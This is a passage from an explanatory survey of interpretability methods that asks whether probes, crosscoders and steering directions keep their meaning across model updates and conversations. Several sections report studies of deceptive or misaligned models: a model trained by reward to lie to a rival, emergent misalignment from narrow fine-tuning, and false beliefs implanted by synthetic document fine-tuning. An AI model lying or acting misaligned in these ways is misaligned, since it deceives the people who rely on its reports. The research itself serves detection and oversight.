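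To test whether the dictionaries transferred simply because the activations had hardly changed, Galichin and colleagues examined the 13% to 17% of tokens (words or parts of words) whose base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9. Even there, the dictionary's error in reconstructing the chat activation was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the difference between the two models' activations. But many of the active features differed. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was 0.1 to 0.5. Each model had 100 active features, so the two shared about 18 to 67 of them. Some of the differences may be trivial, because a small change in an activation can swap features close to the cut-off for the top 100.

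They examined refusal in more detail in one small model, Gemma-2-2B. For the base and chat models separately, they selected the 64 features whose activity on harmful requests most exceeded their activity on harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. However, the two models read the requests in different formats, only one of which included the chat model's special conversation markers, so training may not account for the whole difference.

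Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones. Their measurements support this if a dictionary direction keeps its meaning when it starts to respond to different inputs. The dictionary is fixed in this comparison, so the directions cannot move. Suppose a feature for fictional violence in the base model responds to real requests for help with violence in the chat model. It may still represent violence but apply to more cases, or it may now represent dangerous requests. By the information criterion, the second description could be correct even though the direction is unchanged.

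### How a crosscoder matches features

Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint means that features have to be matched across dictionaries afterwards. *Learning to Read Out*, a 2026 paper on how models learn to turn activations into words, points out that this matching is error-prone because dictionaries trained from different random starts learn partly different features. A *crosscoder* avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once.

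Let a_c(x) be the activation of checkpoint c on input x. The crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(Σ_c E_c a_c(x) + b), and

â_c(x) = D_c f(x) + b_c.

The encoder matrices E_c combine the activations from all the checkpoints into a single list of feature values, f(x), and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each checkpoint's decoder matrix D_c then reconstructs that checkpoint's activation from this list. Training makes the reconstructions â_c(x) accurate while limiting how many features are active.

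Feature 7 therefore has one value per input, shared by all checkpoints, but a separate direction in each checkpoint c, column 7 of D_c. The length of that column measures how strongly the feature is present. If the length is near zero for the base model and large for the chat model, researchers classify the feature as new in the chat model. If the lengths are similar, they classify it as shared, whatever the angle between the two directions.

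Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied the crosscoder to 32 checkpoints from the pre-training of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and then persisted through more than 60% of the checkpoints. Around the same step, most features turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and after that they turned more slowly. The crosscoder is well suited to detecting re-encoding because it matches features by their values instead of their directions, so it can follow a feature through such a turn.

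A crosscoder, like an alignment map, can fail to distinguish a replaced concept from a re-encoded one. Suppose one checkpoint computes ripeness and the next computes redness, and the crosscoder trains only on tomatoes and cherries. One list of values, high for ripe red fruit and low for unripe green fruit, reconstructs both checkpoints' activations. The crosscoder can therefore store the two concepts as one feature with two directions, just as it would store a single concept that had rotated.

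The crosscoder may still merge ripeness and redness into one feature when the training inputs include a few green pears. Suppose 990 fruits are both ripe and red, 5 are only ripe and 5 are only red. With separate features for ripeness in the old checkpoint and redness in the new one, the crosscoder uses 990 × 2 + 10 = 1,990 active features. With one merged feature, it uses 1,000. For a green pear, which is ripe but not red, the correct value is 1 in the old checkpoint and 0 in the new one. A shared value of ½ minimizes the squared error, leaving ¼ in each checkpoint, or 5 in total over the ten fruits that are only ripe or only red. If the total number of active features is fixed, merging frees 990 of them to be used elsewhere. This lowers the overall error if each one reduces the error there by more than 5/990, or about 0.005.

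Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake, recording a single unchanged concept as one that disappeared and another that appeared. The original design doesn't fix the number of active features. It penalizes each feature by its value times the sum of its two column lengths. With a value of 1 and columns of length 1, the penalty for a shared feature is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The penalty for two separate features, one for each model, is also 2, from 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1). Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature and may produce two separate ones. The same penalty can also shrink the base model's column to zero when a feature is only weaker in that model.

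Minder and colleagues checked for these errors by measuring how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the original design labelled 3,176 features as new in the chat model, and most of them failed the check. A crosscoder with a fixed budget across each batch of inputs did much better, and its new features included ones for false information and several triggers of refusal. The fixed budget discourages duplicates, which corrects false reports of new concepts, but it can also merge two concepts that differ on few inputs, as the fruit calculation shows.

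The usual way to interpret a feature doesn't reveal such a merger. Ge and colleagues labelled each feature by the inputs on which it had the highest values. All the checkpoints share these values, so they also share the feature's top examples and label. To see whether a feature's meaning changed, we could compute its value from one checkpoint's evidence at a time, using E_c a_c(x) for each c. A green pear would then get a high value from the old checkpoint and a low one from the new, while the two values would still agree for tomatoes and cherries.

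Some later designs loosen the assumption that a feature is active on the same inputs in every version of the model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) adds a gate for each checkpoint, so a feature can be active for a word at one stage of training and inactive for it at another. Comparing the gates shows which words a feature gains or loses, but not how many it can exchange before we should call it a different feature.

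Other readouts add information about a feature's direction or use. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) records the relative length of a feature's two columns and the angle between them, and so distinguishes shared features that keep the base model's direction from those that change it. A feature whose direction changes could be a re-encoded concept or a replaced one. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) estimate how much removing a feature would impair each checkpoint's choice of the correct verb form. One feature in Pythia responded to "man", usually as a noun but sometimes inside words such as "manned". Its share of the estimated effect was 52% after 1 billion words or word parts of training, 1% after 4 billion and 46% after 286 billion, although its number in the dictionary stayed the same.

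*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary across different language models. Its experiments support the claim that such a dictionary can be learned for the models tested. It presents the idea that the models share representations as background, not as a finding.

### What angles and accuracy leave open

A large angle between a concept's old and new directions is poor evidence that the concept was replaced. In the rotated fruit checkpoint, the ripeness direction turned by 90° but still represented the same thing, and the gorilla probes transferred through layers where their directions had moved far apart. The fixed dictionaries show that a small angle is equally poor evidence that the concept survived. Tsatsos therefore advises auditors to measure a probe's accuracy on the new model instead of inferring it from the angle.

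An auditor can use accuracy to check whether a readout works on prompts like those in the test, but accuracy can stay the same when the concept being tracked changes. Suppose 5% of ripe fruit is green and 5% of unripe fruit is red. A readout that tracks redness perfectly then has an AUC of 0.95 for ripeness. An earlier readout that tracked ripeness but misclassified a random 5% of each class would also have an AUC of 0.95. Replacing the earlier readout with the redness readout would leave the AUC unchanged, but the errors would move from random fruit to ripe green pears and unripe red blackberries. Only comparing the two readouts' scores fruit by fruit would reveal the difference.

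A probe can reach high accuracy even on an untrained network. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* followed harm probes through the training of OLMo, an open language model, and found that part of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts was present before training began. The activations of a network with random weights can still reflect differences in vocabulary and length between the prompts, which a probe can use. The post concludes that a high AUC may reflect the dataset rather than any notion of harm in the model.

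The labels can mislead in the same way. Henry's sentence pairs for "moral valence" were meant to contrast sentences that express a moral judgement with neutral ones, but people who checked a sample found that the supposedly neutral sentences were often morally bad. The probe still found a stable, cleanly separated direction, but it ran from bad to good. Such a probe could stay accurate through every later version of the model without ever having represented what its name suggests.

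## A fixed readout whose verdicts reverse during a conversation

A language model's activations depend on the preceding text as well as on its weights, so a readout's scores can reverse during a conversation even when the weights and the readout stay the same. Since the weights are fixed, further training cannot have rotated the representation, and the reversal must come from how the conversation changes the activations.

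In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a readout for whether an answer is factually correct. After some conversations, the readout scored false answers above true ones.

### Scoring both answers to a question

The researchers, from Google DeepMind, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open language model. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to have the opposite answer, so the correct answers were split evenly between "Yes" and "No". *Generic* questions cover basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity. *Topic* questions are about the subject of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences.

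They added each question to the conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activation on that word. This gives a score even for the answer the model would not have chosen. To get the readout, they trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing.

Let φ(q, a) be the readout's score for answer a to question q, and let a⁺ and a⁻ be the correct and incorrect answers. The *margin score* is

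margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

Suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound in a vacuum, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means that the readout scores the incorrect answers higher overall.

The subtraction rules out two simple explanations for a reversal. If a conversation adds the same constant to every score, as distillation may have done to Tsatsos's harm scores, the constant cancels. If the conversation raises the score of every "Yes" by the same amount, questions whose correct answer is "Yes" gain that amount, the others lose it, and the sum stays the same. A few large reversals could still make the sum negative. But Lampinen and colleagues also plotted the correct and incorrect answers separately, and the reversal was clear there.

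### Opposite day

A script of three exchanges reversed the readout. In the script, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies include the claim that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. Before the script, the readout cleanly separated correct from incorrect answers to new generic questions. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed over the next two exchanges. A readout for ethical answers also reversed, and both results appeared in another model, Qwen3 14B. Gemma's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

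The readout may never have tracked factuality. Let t be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and let e be 1 for the answer that the instructions require and −1 for the other. Suppose the score is a·t + b·e. In the training examples, which have no special instructions, the model should answer correctly, so e = t and the score is (a + b)·t. These examples determine the sum a + b, but not a and b separately. On opposite day, e = −t, so the score becomes (a − b)·t, which reverses if b is larger than a.

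Lampinen and colleagues found this explanation plausible, so they refitted the readout on generic questions with and without the opposite-day script, always labelling answers by whether they were factually correct. These examples force a to exceed b. The main results below use the refitted readout.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much such a refit can change. Language models had to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Gemma-2-9B, one of these models, learned through rewards to lie to the rival every time. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally ranked the true bit almost perfectly backwards in conversations with the rival, with an AUC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the true bit. The second probe also had about twice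 as many training examples, which may explain part of the gain. And because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have just read a retained copy of it.

The choice of labels determines what a refitted readout tracks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be dishonest, and labelled true statements as lies because the user would then expect false ones. Probes trained on ordinary truths did little better than chance on this data, with an AUC of about 0.55, but a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on each. Given those labels, this probe must favour false statements when the prompt asks for them, whereas Jayabahu's second probe kept tracking factual truth. A model's activations can support both kinds of readout.

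In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) traced a similar reversal through a model's layers. They computed the direction from false to true statements separately for prompts that told the model to be honest and prompts that told it to lie. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers, began to separate around layer 9 and were nearly opposite in later layers. The same happened to the direction from left to right when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint, a task that involves no lying. Late layers may therefore represent the answer the task requires, which would explain why a readout fitted there under one instruction reverses under another.

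### Conversations that reverse some answers and not others

Lampinen and colleagues next replayed two conversations to Gemma as though Gemma had taken part in them. In the first, a published conversation, a language model discusses its own consciousness. In the second, a role-play, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. Afterwards, the margin for the topic questions was negative, even with the refitted readout, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same.

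The share of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The identity questions count as generic, but Gemma answered them less accurately after the conversation in which the model had called itself a god. The distinction between generic and topic questions is therefore not perfectly clear.

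The topic margin also reversed when Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth with the side Gemma was taking. Lampinen and colleagues also added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its earlier claims. This moved the topic margin well back towards the correct answers, but not above zero. It also unexpectedly reduced the generic margin, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of the generic questions correctly.

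Fiction had a much weaker effect. The scores hardly changed when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one about a civilisation inside the sun. They shifted somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name.

The reversals appeared in nearly all the layers where the readout worked, from about layer 24 onwards. They were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The evidence comes from only a few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. Lampinen and colleagues note that asking a question may change the role the model is playing.

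### What the readout might track

The refit made the readout work on opposite day, so the readout cannot be tracking only the answer that the instructions require. It could still track something other than the facts that agrees with them in all the training examples. Lampinen and colleagues think the results fit a *role-play* account, in which the model's representations adjust to the character it is playing. The readout would then track what is true from that character's point of view.

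We can add this to the earlier formula. Let r be 1 for the answer that the character sincerely believes and −1 for the other, and let the refitted score be a·t + c·r. A character who plays opposite day still knows that the Earth is smaller than the sun, so r = t in all the training examples, and the refit determines only the sum a + c. After the chakra conversation, the character believes in chakras, so r = −t for chakra questions and the score becomes (a − c)·t, which reverses if c is larger than a. Generic questions keep the score (a + c)·t, because the character has no unusual views about sound or the sun.

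If this is right, the direction kept its meaning and only the character's beliefs changed. As the role account also predicts, scores followed the speaker in an argument, recovered when the model became a critic, and changed less when the model only narrated a story. A lasting change in the model's own beliefs would not explain why the scores changed back with each new speaker.

Alternatively, the direction's meaning may depend on the context. If a conversation made the direction stand for something unrelated to truth, the generic answers should have lost their margin too. They stayed stable, which is evidence against both such a complete replacement and a rotation of all the activations, since a rotation would have affected generic and topic answers alike. The direction could still have taken on a new meaning that agrees with the facts on generic questions, such as "consistent with what the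 model has said so far". Only the topic questions would then reveal the difference.

Lampinen and colleagues' steering experiment gives this account some support. They found another direction that predicts, from the activations just before the answer, whether the model will say "Yes". Adding this direction to the activations pushed the model towards "Yes" when there was no preceding conversation, but towards "No" on the chakra questions after the chakra conversation. However, steering had similar effects before and after the consciousness conversation, even though the factuality margin reversed there too. The experiment also did not steer along the factuality readout itself, so it does not show what that readout represents.

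Context can also change truth scores when it gives no reason to adopt a new belief or role. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed a premise before each statement and measured how this changed a truth probe's output. When they replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters, the output often changed too, although neither should affect whether the statement is true. The role account does not predict these changes, or the drop in the generic margin after the model criticised itself.

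To distinguish the role account from a change of meaning, researchers would need separate readouts for truth and for a character's belief, fitted on examples where the two differ. Schouten and colleagues describe earlier work that did this with short stories and found that linear probes could decode both what the main character believed and what was true. Applying both probes throughout the chakra conversation would show whether the model still represented the facts while the factuality readout tracked the character's beliefs.

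### Characters with outdated beliefs

Another test of the role account is to have a model play someone who sincerely rejects well-established facts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They scored false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

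With a system prompt, the model adopted the character's identity in every test, but the truth scores barely moved. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores by only 0.05. The character's beliefs scored slightly higher than other false claims on the same topics, but they still scored as false.

Adopting a character is therefore not enough to reverse a truth readout. Lampinen and colleagues' conversations may have had a stronger effect because the model had already asserted the claims itself over several exchanges. Gemma was also initially less accurate about consciousness and chakras than about general facts, and less settled answers may be easier to reverse. That would explain why the generic answers did not reverse, without reference to roles. Comparing topic and generic questions that start with equal margins would test this explanation.

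More intensive training had larger effects. *Open Character Training* trains a model on a written description of a character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself. It raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by 0.12. *Emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model misbehave much more widely, raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the character trained on 300 answers defended its false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 62% after Open Character Training and 56% with emergent misalignment.

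Open Character Training also rotated the truth direction. Probes refitted on the new models had an average cosine of 0.40 with the original probe, an angle of about 66°. The refitted probes gave lower scores to modern truths that the character would have rejected, but the original probe did not. Such a discrepancy can come from the refitting alone. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, an old probe and a refitted one were both perfectly accurate on conversations with the ally, but their AUCs on the same conversations with the rival were 0.986 and 0.080. In Sturgeon and colleagues' case, the model's behaviour supports the refitted probes, because the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original.

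The angle alone would not have been conclusive. Among Ying and colleagues' truth probes, the cosine between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while a version weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%. This weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, so it measures how closely they agree on actual inputs.

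### Facts implanted by fine-tuning

Researchers can also train a model to accept a falsehood and see how a truth probe responds. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the model's weights, and *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which worked best. In this last method, a language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume the claim is true, and Llama 3.3 70B trains on 40,000 of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

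The researchers trained a truth probe on each edited model, using true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions. They counted an implant as successful on a test question only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Fine-tuning succeeded for most kinds of claim, but less often for blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Because the researchers refitted the probe for each model, a rotation of the representation during training could not explain the reversals. The pattern looks like a belief change, since the probe still separates ordinary truths from falsehoods but reverses its classification of the claims that the training targeted.

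The persuasive prompt reversed the probe's verdicts about as well as fine-tuning did, but prompted models held the false claims much less firmly. When a second model argued against the claims, prompted models often abandoned them, while fine-tuned models usually defended them. The probe's score therefore does not distinguish a lasting belief from a claim accepted only for the current conversation.

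Persuasive prompts reversed the verdicts of truth probes in Slocum and colleagues' study, but character prompts hardly affected truth probes in Sturgeon and colleagues' study of the same model. This may be because a persuasive prompt presents the claim as a fact, while a character prompt presents it as someone's opinion. The same difference could explain why Gemma's scores changed less after stories than after conversations. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different claims and different probes.

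A later experiment suggests that stating a claim as fact does not always make a model treat it as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false claims in a field marked "facts" in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. They then applied a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" in its output. These words appeared far more often when the field contained a false claim than when the prompt was empty, so the model seemed to represent the claim as false.

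Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned the model on documents about roughly 10,000 false claims, each document preceded by its claim in the same field. After this training, the lens gave similar readings for true claims and for new false ones. The model also acted on the new claims without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before the training. But it abandoned claims under pressure more often than models trained on a single claim, so the absence of words like "false" in the activations does not show that the model firmly believes a claim. The comparison with the original model is indirect, because that model did not go along with the false claims and its activations were therefore measured on text that the fine-tuned model had written. Sutradhar and Roger found similar results when they examined only the prompt.

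One probe can classify a statement as true while another classifies it as false. Slocum and colleagues showed this with a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true statements from false ones, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested them on the remaining topic. These probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but failed on all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about plausible earlier events.

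Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may represent an implanted claim differently without disbelieving it. One of the stricter probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have picked up their style. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also lists easily readable traces in a model's representations as a known limit of synthetic document fine-tuning. The probe's training included implanted true claims from similar documents, which should have reduced its reliance on such traces. When Slocum and colleagues left those claims out, the probe caught more of the plausible falsehoods, which suggests that some of its success without them came from recognising synthetic text.

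## Interventions: testing what the network does with a direction

A readout's scores show what a direction responds to, but not whether the network uses it. Slocum and colleagues found that two truth probes can disagree about the same statement, and the model may use neither when it chooses an answer. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers change an activation partway through the computation and see what happens to the output.

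### Adding a vector and swapping a value

Suppose the fruit network gives two answers about each photograph: whether to eat the fruit now and which colour bin to put it in. In the old checkpoint, ripeness drives the eating answer and redness drives the bin answer. We want to know whether the carried ripeness direction has the same effect in the new checkpoint.

*Steering* adds a vector to the activation. The old checkpoint places the unripe cherry at (−2, −1). Adding (4, 0) moves it to (2, −1), the position of the ripe cherry, and the answer changes to "eat now". In the rotated checkpoint, the carried vector is (0, 4), which moves the unripe cherry from (1, −2) to (1, 2). If the answer changes to "eat now", the direction has kept its effect. If the later layers now use the direction for sorting, the network puts the cherry in the red bin and its answer about eating stays the same.

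*Interchange*, also called activation patching, takes the new value from a real input. We run the network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, and give the base's activation the source's value along one direction. For a direction d of length 1, the activation becomes

h_base + [d·(h_source − h_base)] d.

If the base is the unripe tomato, (−2, 1), and the source is the ripe cherry, (2, −1), then swapping along (1, 0) gives (2, 1), the ripe tomato. The swap changes the ripeness but not the size.

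Both tests can use ordinary fruit such as tomatoes and cherries, even though ripeness and redness agree on every one of them. "Eat now" and "red bin" are different answers, so the tests can show which answer the direction drives without needing a fruit like a green pear, where ripeness and redness differ.

Steering a model far enough in almost any direction can change its answer, so these experiments need a control. Sadeghi and Becker steered three language models towards admitting ignorance. On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the share of "I don't know" answers rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount raised that share by 7, 9 and 1 points.

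### Reading and steering favour different directions

Many researchers steer with the same direction that detects a concept, but this can change more than the concept, because a good detector also has to cancel out noise. Suppose the first number in an activation is ripeness plus glare from the lamp, and the second is glare alone. The readout (1, −1) subtracts the glare and recovers ripeness exactly. The difference between the average activations for ripe and unripe fruit points along (1, 0), because glare is the same on average for both. Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second number, which is the network's estimate of the glare.

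Sadeghi and Becker measured this difference with a family of directions that runs from one kind to the other:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference between the two class means, Σ is the within-class covariance, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, and a large λ leaves the direction of the mean difference almost unchanged. τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the glare example, w(λ) points along (1, −1) as λ approaches zero, along (2, −1) at λ = τ, and along (1, 0) as λ grows without limit.

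They tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference itself in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, for truthfulness and positive sentiment. They compared steering effects at a fixed side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences, so that a direction could not appear more effective just by disturbing the model more.

Reading worked best near λ = τ, where its AUC was 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, its AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. A wider test covered ten layers in each model. In 59 of its 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best reading direction.

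The effect of using the wrong direction varied. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for reading and steering. They computed all the directions from the formula, so the results may not hold exactly for probes trained in the usual way.

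They then carried both kinds of direction between the three models, using the separate rules for readouts and added vectors. There were twelve cases, six ordered pairs of models for each of two concepts. Let B be the model that receives the direction. The two measures were

- reading: (AUC of the carried probe − ½) / (AUC of B's own probe − ½);
- steering: effect of the carried mean difference / effect of B's own mean difference.

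The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's performance above chance. The carried mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of the 12 cases, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe did.

This is a tendency, not a firm result. By the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive. AUC also compresses differences near its maximum. Measured by class separation instead, the probes kept 65% to 79%, and did better than steering in nine cases. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on neutral text, and the maps were less accurate on the texts about truth and sentiment, which may account for some of the lost steering effect.

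The models came from different families, so the figures don't measure how much steering survives an update to a single model. They do show that a carried vector can lose half its effect even when there is no reason to think the concept was replaced. A researcher comparing two checkpoints should therefore carry a reading direction and a steering direction separately, and compare the carried steering direction's effect with that of a mean difference computed on the new checkpoint.

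### Directions that respond but do not steer

The gap can be much wider for the features of a sparse autoencoder, which researchers usually label by the inputs that activate them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes *input features*, which respond to patterns in the text, from *output features*, which make particular words more likely. Few features in its experiments on Gemma 2 were both. For example, one feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but steering with it at high strength only made the model repeat "school".

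A weak effect may also mean that the researcher steered too gently or with too few features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), steering with a feature labelled as mentions of tennis first changed a model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer. The model wrote about tennis only when the strength was doubled. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that when a single philosophy feature was used to steer outputs on unrelated topics, none of 45 contained philosophical vocabulary. With three related features at the same coefficient, 32 of 36 did. The sum of three vectors is usually longer than a single vector, which may explain part of the difference.

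The result also depends on where and when researchers intervene. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies a set of directions that had large effects under some edits and none under others. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers, preceded by a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The differences in activation between the two conditions pointed in similar directions across four unrelated domains, including code and sports.

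Editing the activations along these directions changed how often the model gave misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on bad advice about a narrow topic made 27.7% of the model's answers to other questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the figure was 0.0%, compared with 27.5% after removing the same number of random directions. Adding the directions to the activations of the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the bad advice, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

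Edits to the weights along the same directions had almost no effect. When Nadaf blocked weight updates along them during fine-tuning, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block. Three kinds of weight edit after training also failed. In one, Nadaf removed the directions from the weights that write to the activations, then added them back to the activations in increasing doses. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the newly extracted signal lay in the space that the edit was meant to clear. According to Nadaf, training writes the behaviour through other weight directions, which overlap with the edited ones barely more than chance would predict.

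Someone who had tried only the weight edits might have concluded that the model did not use these directions. The successful edit also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent a reckless speaker at all. All the results come from one model.

### Finding the match through swaps

Interventions can also be used to find the alignment map, not just to test one found by comparing activations. *Distributed alignment search* does this within a single network. A researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables, such as "if ripe, eat now", and trains a rotation of the network's activations so that swapping certain rotated coordinates changes the network's output in the same way that swapping a variable changes the algorithm's. The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps after which the network's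 output matches the algorithm's.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended the method to pairs of networks. Each network gets its own matrix, Q₁ or Q₂, which rotates its activations and may rescale them uniformly. A swap from network 1 into network 2 produces

h₂′ = Q₂⁻¹[(I − D) Q₂h₂ + D Q₁h₁],

where D keeps the shared coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The method takes the shared part from network 1 and everything else from network 2, then rotates the result back so that network 2 can continue. Training adjusts both matrices until the outputs after swaps are correct. It uses swaps in both directions and also swaps within each network, which discourage the shared part from including activity that does not affect behaviour.

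We can copy the ripeness value from the old checkpoint's activation for a ripe cherry into the rotated checkpoint's activation for an unripe tomato. The old activation is (2, −1), which Q₁ leaves unchanged. The new activation is (−1, −2), which Q₂ rotates to (−2, 1). Replacing the first coordinate with 2 gives (2, 1), and undoing the rotation gives (−1, 2), the new checkpoint's activation for a ripe tomato. The swap succeeds if the new checkpoint then outputs "eat now".

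This search does not favour directions with high variance. In the ten-coordinate example, the best rotation sent the ripeness axis to an axis for indoor and outdoor photographs. Swapping values of this coordinate would never produce "eat now", so the accuracy of those swaps would stay low. If ripeness had moved elsewhere in the network, the search could find it there, and the researcher would see that the rotation had carried the ripeness direction to the wrong place.

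Grant compared the method with correlational scores on networks that had to count a row of symbols and then produce the same number of responses. For the input layers of recurrent networks that differed only in their random starts, swaps worked well but RSA gave a low score, largely because it used rank correlation. An ordinary correlation brought the score close to its maximum. Between recurrent networks and transformers, swaps of hidden states transferred little of the behaviour, and Grant thinks the CKA and RSA scores may overstate the similarity. Earlier work showed that a recurrent network keeps a running count in its state, but these transformers recount the symbols at every step, so changing one state does not change the count. The failed swaps therefore show that the transformer does not use that state as a running count, though it may still represent number in another way.

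Swapping was also a stricter test than stitching. A rank-2 stitch transferred the counting behaviour almost perfectly, whereas the swaps needed about four dimensions. A stitch replaces the whole activation, so it can draw on information that the sender contains but does not use, and it needs to produce only one workable activation for each answer. A swapped value has to work with the rest of the receiving activation.

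Grant's closest experiment to comparing checkpoints used copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that Grant had fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Swaps between two toxic copies produced the expected words more often than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic copy. Swaps between two non-toxic copies had no significant advantage over these mixed swaps. Most of Grant's other experiments used very small networks, and the method does not guarantee that the swapped part contains only information the networks normally use.

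### Pathways that the network leaves idle

That last problem has a history. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can change the output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. A fruit network with three units shows how. The first unit tracks ripeness, but the later layers ignore it. The second is always zero, although the later layers would respond if it changed. The third tracks ripeness and drives the answer. Let

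"eat now" score = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit).

An unripe fruit gives the activation (−2, 0, −2) and a score of −2, and a ripe one gives (2, 0, 2) and a score of 2. Swapping only the first unit or only the second leaves the score unchanged. But if we swap along the diagonal between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the unripe fruit's activation becomes (0, 2, −2), and its score rises to 4 − 2 = 2. This direction therefore appears to represent ripeness, even though it plays no part in the network's normal decision.

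Makelov and colleagues suggest splitting the direction into the part that can affect later layers and the part that can't, then repeating the swap with only the first part. In this example, the first part is the second unit, and the effect disappears. They also suggest checking whether that part varies across ordinary inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) write in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues disputed the interpretation of such a pathway as dormant.

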